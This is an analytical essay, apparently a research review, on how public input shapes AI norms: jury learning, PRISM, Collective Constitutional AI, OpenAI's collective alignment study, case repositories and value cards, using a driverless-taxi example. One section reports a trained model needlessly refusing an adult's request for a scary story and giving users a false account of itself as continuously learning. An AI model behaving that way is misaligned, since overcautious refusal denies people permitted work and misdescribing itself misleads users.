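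Not everyone was reassured. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair, but trusted the organisation less. She also had no way of knowing whether other participants had put as much effort into their models as she had.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

The food-donation project needed several sessions with every stakeholder. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead used existing labels. Its dataset held 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators (people who label data) on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had given their gender, race, political affiliation and other characteristics. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

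Jury learning keeps the five ratings separate instead of merging them into one label, which is the usual approach. A neural network predicts the rating an annotator would give a comment, based on the comment's text and what the network has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to. The person running the system then describes the jurors they want for a jury, which usually has twelve seats. For a comment about women's rights, they might reserve six seats for women. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result.

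Predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same answer for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's groups had an error of 0.81, so modeling people individually accounted for much of the gain.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people found in the original data. These juries reached a different verdict from the standard model on about 14% of comments, mostly ones that annotators had disagreed about more than usual. The two sets of verdicts also came from different types of model, so the change in jurors may not account for the whole 14%.

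A taxi developer could use this method to see how a jury with six cyclists would judge a stop. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict, so a passenger could learn that the jury would allow the stop if two wheelchair users replaced two of the cyclists. The passenger would then know whose judgement was decisive, but not the reasons behind that judgement.

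Real jurors talk to each other and may change their minds, but Gordon and colleagues state that their system does not draw on this deliberation. Unlike the participants in the food project, the annotators never saw or approved the predictions made in their name. The researchers recommend that stakeholders help check the models and that organisations publish the composition of their juries. They warn that an operator could still leave out a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

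*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests WeBuildAI's method of letting models vote as one way to govern AI systems built from models that different people contribute. However, the researchers assembled and ran their test systems themselves, and leave collective governance to future work.

### Keeping people and reasons in the data

Jury learning depends on data that show who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains such data for language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought an AI should behave, including a short set of instructions for it in their own words. They then talked with 21 different models, in some conversations about anything they liked, in others about their values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation,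 up to four models answered, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for preferring the best answer and wrote comments on the conversation.

In the survey, most people agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed widely about whether an AI should reflect their values. The qualities they called important were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task, the models or the conversations may partly explain this mismatch. Similarly, the 412 Food Rescue staff member's rules and comparisons conflicted. A dataset with only one kind of answer would have hidden the difference.

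People can also choose only from the options they are given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if every available answer is secular, the data cannot show this difference.

To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or personal autonomy. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers fell in a range covering only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers independently,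 at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

The more varied answers also worked better for training models towards a particular set of values. Training on the usual answers had little effect, while models trained on the varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Another language model both chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results, so these tests show that models could learn the preferences from the varied answers, not that people were happier with the models.

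Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a dataset, Community Alignment. The table compares it with PRISM and HH, an older dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Ratings traceable to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
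| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On individual comparisons |

Annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. One preferred an answer because it recognised that children develop at their own pace. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a researcher can see where they disagreed and, for some of them, read why. For the taxi, this would mean showing the same stop to ten people and asking each for a sentence of explanation. Some of the stops shown would be pick-ups that the company would never have proposed.

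### Same verdict, opposite reasons

Suppose two people watch the taxi videos and both choose the car park. One thinks taxis should never stop on the road. The other thinks they should normally collect passengers at the kerb, but objects here because the taxi would block a cycle lane. They give the same answer, but they would disagree about a quiet street without a cycle lane.

More comparisons can solve part of this problem. A second pair of videos, set on a quiet street, would distinguish the two people, and the food project varied its factors at random for much the same reason. But this works only for factors that somebody thought to include. The food project's eight factors did not include an organisation's food preferences, for example, and one staff member at 412 Food Rescue pointed out that a computer would never know that people at one organisation love peaches and bake them into pies.

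Even a model that predicts every current choice may fail when circumstances change. Two people may both object to blocking the cycle lane, one because it endangers cyclists and the other because it is illegal. If the city legalises short stops there, the second person may drop the objection while the first keeps it, a difference that a model could not predict from their past choices alone.

A rating or choice given without a reason is also hard to discuss. If a cyclist writes that stopping taxis force bicycles into traffic, the company can reply that its taxis will stop only where there is a separate cycle track. If the cyclist only clicks on the car park video, the company has nothing to reply to and can only count how many other people clicked on it.

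### Discussing a readable model

Defenders of ratings can answer that people may also discuss the model built for each person. Lee and colleagues argue that the models in their project gave stakeholders and staff a concrete starting point for discussing their similarities and differences. The staff member who reconsidered what volunteers wanted is good evidence for this. She might not have reconsidered after a meeting, where the volunteers who disliked long drives could have done most of the talking.

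There is less evidence that people then deliberated. Most sessions were individual, and only five participants attended the one workshop. They discussed their models and how much influence each group should have, but Lee and colleagues do not report anyone changing their model in response to another person's argument. The volunteer who was disappointed by the staff's weights could only hope that the staff would see the difference and reconsider. The participants also broadly agreed on principles, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that more polarised groups might need public deliberation as well.

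Weights can also hide the structure of a norm. The following invented formula reproduces part of the taxi norm, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lets the taxi stop if the score is above zero:

score = 2 × passenger waiting − 2 × parking nearby − 1

With no passenger, the score is negative, so the taxi may not stop. A waiting passenger raises the score to 1, and nearby parking lowers it to −1. These results are right, but a police officer reading the formula would see a penalty for parking, not a condition that cancels the company's exception. The officer also wouldn't learn who had asked for the condition or why.

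Readable models have also been small so far. Lee and colleagues used only eight factors and say that models with hundreds would need new ways of explaining them. In jury learning, the network represents what it has learned about each annotator as a list of 32 numbers, and nobody can read a norm from those numbers. Gordon and colleagues suggest a public version of their tool in which people could try out different juries and challenge the choice of jurors. That would allow a useful debate about who should decide, though not directly about what the norm should be.

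The written explanations in Community Alignment are more promising, because another person can understand and dispute them. Developers can also use them, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that builds such explanations into training. But the annotators wrote them to justify their own choices, and the dataset does not include replies from anyone else.

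## Can written principles serve both discussion and training?

A written principle states a norm explicitly, while people have to guess the norm behind a rating. If the taxi company proposes that a taxi should never make another road user brake or swerve, a cyclist can accept the principle, reject it or ask for different wording. *Living constitutions* (2026), which draws on constitutional law, treats a language model's constitution as something people can read, cite and argue with.

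### How a principle becomes a training signal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed Constitutional AI, the method of training a model on a constitution. The model first learns from its own revised drafts. A judge model then compares pairs of new answers, usually following an instruction of the form "Choose the response that is more X".

Suppose a customer asks the taxi company's chatbot how to make a driverless taxi wait in a cycle lane. Of two candidate answers, one explains a trick, and the other refuses and gives directions to the nearest car park. The judge model receives the question, both answers and an instruction to choose the one that least encourages unlawful acts, and it picks the refusal. That choice enters the training data in the same form as a human labeller's choice, and a reward model learns to predict thousands of choices like it.

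The reward model learns which answer the judge preferred but not which principle led to that choice. People can still read the constitution, but the scores used to train the model are as hard to inspect as scores learned from human ratings. *Living constitutions* also notes that the quality of the judge's feedback depends on its capabilities, so the judge must be able to apply the principle well.

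Because the judge uses one randomly chosen principle at a time, subjects with more principles get more weight. In a list of 75, each principle is used in about 1.3% of comparisons on average. If five of them concern honesty, those five are used in nearly 7%, even if nobody thinks honesty deserves five times the weight of a subject with one principle. This method also doesn't resolve conflicts between principles. If one comparison rewards a frank answer and the next a gentle one, the reward model learns some mixture of the two.

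### Statements from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which members of the public supplied the principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States to form a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted many useless submissions.

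Participants used a modified version of Polis, voting "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each statement. In trials, people without examples had often been confused about what to write, so the researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

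Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The researchers removed unsuitable statements, which left 275, so a typical participant voted on about one in seven of those. Participants could vote against a statement they disliked or write a rival one, but they could not ask its author what it meant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants deliberate might have produced more considered views.

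### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes. In this project, it placed people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divided the map into two groups. The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so the exact split is uncertain. The groups can also help discussion, because participants can look up the statements that best represent people who think differently, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains.

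The researchers ranked statements by how well they did in both groups, using a measure they call group-aware consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the calculation. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement, then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

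The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. "Pass" counts as a vote, so a participant who passes lowers the score as much as one who disagrees.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about taxis, and Polis has divided them into groups of 800 and 200.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Total support | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
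| X | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 76% | 0.18 |
| Y | 480 of 800 | 130 of 200 | 61% | 0.39 |

For X, the calculation is 721/802 × 41/202, or 0.899 × 0.203. For Y, it is 481/802 × 131/202, or 0.600 × 0.649. Y ranks higher although 150 fewer people support it, because most of the smaller group rejects X.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, since one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well. But the score protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. Passengers who cannot walk from a car park may vote like everyone else on most subjects. The software would then spread them across the groups, and their objection to a single statement would barely change its score. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with the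 choice of groups. Scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three.

### Editing the statements

The votes did not produce a constitution by themselves. Huang and colleagues describe four rounds of editing:

1. **Moderation.** The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand. They rewrote others, so that "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". They rejected a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because changing its constitution would not enable it to do so.
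2. **Selection.** Two people divided the statements into separate ideas. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which with two groups means about 85% agreement in each.
3. **Merging.** Three people independently combined statements that expressed similar ideas and settled their differences by consensus.
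4. **Rewording.** The researchers turned each statement into an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The researchers chose the cut-off to suit training. They wanted the new constitution to be similar to the old one in length and density because they were using the same training algorithms and did not want them to fail. They acknowledge that no single threshold was correct.

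Selection also removed the subjects on which participants disagreed. One proposed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to be included in the constitution. The model may still have to choose between these priorities in a conversation, without guidance from participants.

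Merging sometimes changed what a statement was about. The researchers combined "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement against encouraging users to harm themselves or others. The combined principle covers only encouragement, although a separate principle deals with harm caused by the AI itself. Participants never voted on the combined wording. The researchers merged duplicates partly to avoid giving repeated ideas extra weight, but did not entirely succeed. At least four of the final 75 principles are about giving truthful or honest answers, and only one concerns people with disabilities.

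Rewording turned prohibitions into comparisons. Participants supported the statement that the AI should never provide misinformation, but the closest principle in the final list favours the response "least intended to provide misinformation". The new wording adds intention, and the judge must pick a winner even when both answers are false. Similarly, teaching a taxi to rank two illegal stops correctly does not teach it that both are forbidden.

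A sentence can include an exception, however. Anthropic's own constitution favours answers that do not offer medical advice, but allows general questions about biology and medicine. The taxi company could write its exception for picking up passengers in the same way, and the police could add their parking condition. Neither constitution gives reasons for its principles. The researchers published the anonymised votes and a table of the mergers, so a reader can trace many principles back to participants' statements, but not to the reasons for those statements.

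### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues compared the public constitution with one that Anthropic published in 2023 and used to train Claude, and estimated that about half of the concepts overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour rather than discouraging bad behaviour. Anthropic's constitution favoured answers that were suitable for children and did not suggest medical authority. Participants had seen a starting statement against giving official professional advice, but no similar statement reached the final list.

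The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, and tested both.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo, a rating system familiar from chess, turns wins and losses into points. The raters talked to two models at once and chose the better answer at each turn, giving 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The 22-point difference on the last line was barely significant, and corresponds to winning only about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table labels this test "harmfulness" and its text "harmlessness", so there is some doubt about which model did better.

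The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility. The model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong political opinions can still want an impartial chatbot, so a model that follows their norms need not share their opinions.

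Individual answers show how literally training can apply a principle. The public constitution has a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. Some of the people who agreed with the principle may have been thinking of threats or sinister remarks, and may have had no objection to a ghost story for an adult.

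In another example, the researchers asked whether the models could learn new things. The public model's answer was that it continuously learned and became smarter with more data, while the other model's answer was that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The public constitution includes a principle favouring answers that show learning from mistakes, and the researchers present the public model's answer as consistent with it. But that answer gives users a misleading picture of how a chatbot works, despite the constitution's several principles about truthfulness. Because the researchers wrote their questions to bring out differences between the models, these examples do not show how often such problems occur.

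### Judging examples before changing the rules

Participants in that project voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study that began with examples of behaviour instead. OpenAI wanted to compare public views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests whose best answer people might reasonably disagree about. For each request, they ranked four answers, explained their choices, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from the model GPT-4o.

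OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The researchers tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the aim of each change.

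The researcher could notice things the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated process could handle far more responses, but its proposals depended on how the ranking model interpreted the existing text.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news site's summary of the announcement, reports the following main outcomes.

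| Subject | Outcome | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | OpenAI clarified that the models may produce it, whatever the political topic |
| More narrowly tailored political content | Declined | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and product development |

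OpenAI reasonably argues that participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Similarly, a taxi passenger may rank stopping at the kerb first without thinking about the effect of a thousand taxis doing it every morning. But OpenAI could have explained the wider risk to participants and asked them to judge again, rather than weighing it internally. It also did not show participants the final proposals, and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

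*CoVal*, a later project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), addresses the missing reasons more directly. It pairs contested requests with explicit criteria from the public, so a reader can see which answer people preferred and why. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to produce the scores. A criterion such as "warns the passenger before moving to another pick-up point" could therefore start a discussion about the taxi and also help to score its behaviour.

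### Who writes developers' constitutions?

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of 58 short instructions for comparing answers. Huang and colleagues explain that a small group of developers chose the principles, drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, good practice in online safety and principles proposed by other organisations. The public constitution was an experiment run alongside it.

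By contrast, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as an evolving document that combines background values with explicit rules, and explains a process for changing individual parts. OpenAI published the first version in 2024. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update based on outside feedback and further research. By then, OpenAI had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

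The two companies have therefore involved the public at different points, and the public had the most influence where the company's own policies were least at stake. In Anthropic's experiment, participants supplied most of the content and researchers edited it. In OpenAI's study, participants reacted to examples, and their reactions could lead the company to amend a text it had written. OpenAI also ranks instructions by authority, and says that it is less likely to accept public changes to higher-ranked rules.

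Published principles are useful even if the public didn't write them. Anthropic points out that developers can state in plain language the values that steer a model, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this makes those values easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of anonymous labellers. For example, if a taxi company publishes a rule, a cyclist who disagrees with it can object to that specific rule.

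### Same words, different readings

The main objection to written principles is that people can agree on the wording and still apply it differently. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise a principle in Anthropic's 2023 constitution that favours answers supporting "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", because people may have entirely different ideas of freedom and the principle does not specify when each value applies. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* suggests that many people also agree on having a model spec but picture different uses for it, and so would want different contents.

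The votes in the public experiment cannot rule this out. Huang and colleagues measured how far participants disagreed about each statement with a simple index:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

A statement scores 1 if participants split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, and 0 if they are unanimous. A statement with 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing scores 0.25, which was also the median for all statements. The researchers conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and that this common ground could guide training.

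That conclusion may be too hopeful. The final constitution asks for the response that has "the most good qualities" or is most "acceptable" or "worthwhile". Hardly anyone would vote against these principles, even people who disagree about a taxi on the kerb. A high cut-off probably makes the problem worse, because a vague statement can win 85% of both groups more easily than one that settles a dispute. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how a model should carry it out.

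Defenders of open wording reply that no list can cover every case. A rule about car parks within 40 metres works poorly when the nearest one is flooded, but a rule against putting others in danger still gives some guidance. Lawyers have long debated a version of this question. *Living constitutions* cites the view that constitutional law must respond to changing circumstances and values, and applies it to constitutions for AI.

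Experiments on phrasing give this reply some support. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing and testing constitutions, summarises work by Kundu and colleagues that compared general and specific principles. A few general principles about what is good for humanity were enough to produce relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles helped to control finer details of behaviour. This suggests that general wording works where people already share a broad understanding, as most do that an assistant shouldn't help someone build a bomb. The taxi company and the police already agree that taxis should be safe, so they need specific wording for the details.

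The comparison with law is also limited, because a court normally publishes its reasons for interpreting an open phrase as it does, and the losing side may be able to appeal. A judge model interprets the phrase thousands of times during training, usually with nobody present to object. Its interpretation can also depend on which model the developer uses. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply differently and so disagree on how to rank the same answers.

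OpenAI's study offers a way to find out where this matters, by separating clarifications from changes of principle. A principle needs clarifying when it already fits the behaviour participants want but its wording allows another reading. It needs changing when it does not support what participants want. The taxi company could use the same test by showing people a judge model's verdicts on particular stops. If the police reject a verdict but accept the rule, the rule needs clearer wording, but rewording will not help if they reject the rule as well.

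The objection is therefore strongest when stakeholders approve principles without seeing examples of what follows from them. Open wording can still be reasonable once stakeholders have seen how the judge applies it, since they know roughly what they are accepting. They would have to check again if the judge changed, because a new model may apply the same wording differently. Concrete cases can also help make the principle more precise by showing people where they interpret it differently.

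### Finding principles in people's choices

Developers can also work backwards, from choices to principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with a set of comparisons and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices:

best constitution = the c with at most n principles that maximises agreement(p, p_c)

Here p stands for the original choices, and p_c for the choices a language model makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The limit n keeps the constitution short enough to read.

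The algorithm first uses a language model to propose principles that might explain the choices. It then groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group to remove duplicates. Finally, it tests the remaining principles against the original comparisons and keeps those that do well enough.

Suppose people have judged 100 pairs of taxi videos. The principle "Prefer a nearby car park to stopping on the road" might reproduce 84 of their choices. Adding "unless the passenger cannot walk from it" might raise this to 91. The company and the police could then discuss this sentence instead of a column of scores, and examine the nine remaining choices for considerations it leaves out.

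However, a good match does not show why people chose as they did, because principles based on different reasons can reproduce the same choices. The method can also pick up habits that nobody would defend. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, "Prefer the longer answer" may match their choices well. *Inverse Constitutional AI* presents finding such biases as one use of the method. The people whose choices produced the principles should have the chance to remove some before anyone trains a taxi on them.

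## What do concrete cases and stated values add?

The taxi company and the police could discuss particular stops and record a verdict on each, instead of arguing over a vague rule such as "stop only when reasonable". Or each side could explain what it cares about when it judges a stop, since people who want different rules may care about similar things. OpenAI's grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI funded an early project using each approach.

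### Building a collection of cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose collecting example requests to an AI system, each with a judgement of which answers would be appropriate. They intend such a case repository to complement a constitution, not replace it. Their example is an AI that gives legal advice, and the process has four steps:

1. **Seed cases.** The researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a free mobile game that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
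2. **Dimensions.** Experts discuss which facts affect the kind of answer they would find appropriate. Twenty legal experts took part in six online workshops in August 2023. For the game company, the facts they named included where it operates, whether children play, and whether the advertisers also collect data.
3. **Variations.** The language model GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension. Its three versions of the advertisers' role had them collecting no data, collecting data without sharing it, and sharing it with the company.
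4. **Judgements.** Members of the public rate possible answers for appropriateness and for the risk of harm to themselves or to others who ask the same question. They can also correct the cases that the model invented.

The public rates five types of answer: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites facts, and a follow-up question.

For the taxi, a seed case might be a stop outside a station. Road safety experts could name traffic speed, cycle lanes and the distance to the nearest car park as dimensions to vary, and residents could judge the resulting cases. If residents accept the stop when the car park is 200 metres away but reject it at 50, the limit lies between the two. The parties would then have some evidence for the distance in their definition of "parking nearby".

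A repository can easily hold exceptions, because an exception is a similar case with a different verdict. It captures reasons less well, because the experts explain their views to each other but the public gives only ratings. The reasons and the verdicts therefore come from different people. Feng and colleagues report the workshops and some of the invented cases, but no public ratings, so it is unclear how much people would agree.

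One argument for using cases is that people would agree about them more than they do about principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* traces the approach to common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. People can often settle a particular case when they could not agree on a general principle or its meaning. The paper's author has since begun working with the case repository team, so this is a sympathetic account. The method also has roots in casuistry, the case-by-case moral reasoning of theologians and lawyers from the 14th to the 17th century. Feng and colleagues note that modern scholars rejected casuistry because it could be manipulative.

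### Discussing cases while writing rules

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cases help people write rules together. On its website, users propose and edit rules. They can attach a case to a rule and label whether the rule, as written, allows the case, disallows it or is unclear. They vote separately on whether the case should be allowed, regardless of the rule. When the label and the majority vote conflict, the site suggests editing the rule. It makes no suggestion when most users are unsure about the case, because they need to discuss it before changing the rule.

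This separates problems of wording from disagreements about substance, like OpenAI's distinction between clarifying a principle and changing it. If a cyclist adds a case in which the taxi blocks a cycle lane and the votes split evenly, the group has to discuss whether the taxi should stop there before editing the rule.

In a three-day study, 68 students in two university courses wrote rules for using generative AI in their own coursework. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to the full website or to a version without the case features, though students using the simpler version could still bring up cases in discussion. At the end, each group voted on its own rules.

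| | Class 1, simpler version | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler version | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with strong support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A rule had strong support if its votes in favour exceeded its votes against by more than half the number of students in the group. Entropy measures how divided a vote was:

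entropy = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p and q are the shares of votes for and against. An even split gives an entropy of 1 and a unanimous vote gives 0. One PolicyCraft rule passed 18 to 1, which gives 0.30, and another failed 4 to 13, which gives 0.79. Entropy measures how divided the voters are, so a group that unites against a rule also scores low.

The percentages make the two classes look more alike than they were. In the first class, students using PolicyCraft wrote twice as many strongly supported rules as the other group. In the second, they wrote only one more, and their higher percentage came mainly from having three unsuccessful proposals, compared with the other group's twelve.

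Students using PolicyCraft found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. The share of rule changes based on specific cases was similar with PolicyCraft (58%) and without it (53%). But 32% of the changes with PolicyCraft responded to a case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups. So the main benefit may have been seeing each other's cases, since students were already thinking of their own.

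The PolicyCraft rules were not clearly better than the other set. Students from outside the two courses rated the strongly supported rules without knowing how each set had been written, and their ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about what was allowed, while others thought they had too much detail to keep track of. One instructor considered the PolicyCraft rules much better. The other valued their nuance but found them repetitive and could not say which set was better overall. Both instructors wanted students to have more help combining and generalising their rules.

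Some of the improvement may be due to PolicyCraft's AI assistants, which suggested cases and wording and were missing from the simpler version, rather than to the cases themselves. Two of the researchers taught the courses, and the groups were small. On the other hand, the students knew their rules would shape the official course policy, which gave them more reason to take the task seriously than people usually have in an experiment.

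### Using cases to train and check an agent

The students wrote their rules for people, but judged cases can also guide an agent. The simplest use is as a test. A developer holds back some judged stops, runs the taxi's software on them, and counts how often its choices match the judgments. Large collections of moral test cases already exist. Klingefjord and colleagues describe one that labels pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground as unacceptable. They object that such easy cases reveal little about the ambiguous questions people actually ask. Feng and colleagues plan to test their repository on several models in future work.

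Cases can also serve as training examples. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) builds on an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about detailed written safety rules. The paper compares these rules to statutes and cases to precedents, and argues that fixed rules alone do not capture decisions that depend on context. Its method trains models on cases of correct and incorrect behaviour, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the models' own reasoning. The models became less harmful and refused fewer harmless requests. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn from cases, but the benchmarks measured safety and usefulness. A taxi company would also need to know whether residents thought the taxi's behaviour matched their verdicts.

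The third use needs no training. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a process for finding past cases that may be relevant, selecting those that count as precedents, and using them to judge the new case. People follow the process with an interactive tool in one version, and a language model follows it through prompts in the other. If residents withdraw a verdict, the developer only has to delete the case for the next decision to stop relying on it. Feng and colleagues also point out that a repository kept outside the model can be used with other models. Looking up precedents would probably be too slow for every step of the taxi's training, but a developer could use them to label a sample of stops and train a faster model on the labels.

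### When is one case like another?

A precedent applies only to similar cases, and people may dispute what counts as similar. Suppose residents have judged two stops on the same quiet street. They allowed one for a wheelchair user when there was no car park nearby. They rejected the other, for a passenger who could walk, because there was a car park 30 metres away. If a wheelchair user is now waiting 30 metres from that car park, the new case resembles the first in the passenger's needs and the second in having a car park nearby.

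The new case differs from the allowed stop only in the parking and from the rejected stop only in the passenger's mobility. A simple measure of distance adds up the weights of the features that differ:

distance = sum of the weights of all features on which two cases differ

If parking has a weight of 2 and mobility a weight of 1, the new case is closer to the rejected stop, and the taxi must drive on. If the weights are reversed, it may stop. Whoever chose the weights therefore decided the new case, even though the residents judged both precedents. A similar choice is built into software that compares written descriptions, but it is harder to see there.

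The repository process offers a partial answer. Because experts name the dimensions openly, residents can see which features matter and judge the missing combination directly. Feng and colleagues would also add any request without a closely related precedent to the repository. However, the software needs a similarity measure to detect that a precedent is missing. In the example, it would find two close precedents and might never ask for a judgment on the missing combination.

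The selection step in *Case Law Grounding* helps in a different way by letting a person or model reject a case that looks similar but differs in an important respect. If the taxi company published the precedent behind each decision, a passenger could argue that it did not apply. The similarity measure would still influence the decision, but people could challenge its results.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that such case-based methods require deciding in advance who counts as an expert. For the legal workshops, the researchers judged expertise by degrees, licences and professional practice. Under a similar test, a wheelchair user might not qualify as an expert on taxi stops, even though she might be the only person to mention the height of the kerb.

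### From slogans to value cards

Klingefjord and colleagues try to find expertise among ordinary participants by asking what they care about. They build on the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person values for its own sake.

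The researchers record a value as a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. The card shows what a person means by a word like "honesty". For example, the researchers show three cards that people might all call "honesty". The first concerns the strength of the evidence for a claim, the second how a listener might misunderstand it, and the third whether speakers feel that their words are true to themselves.

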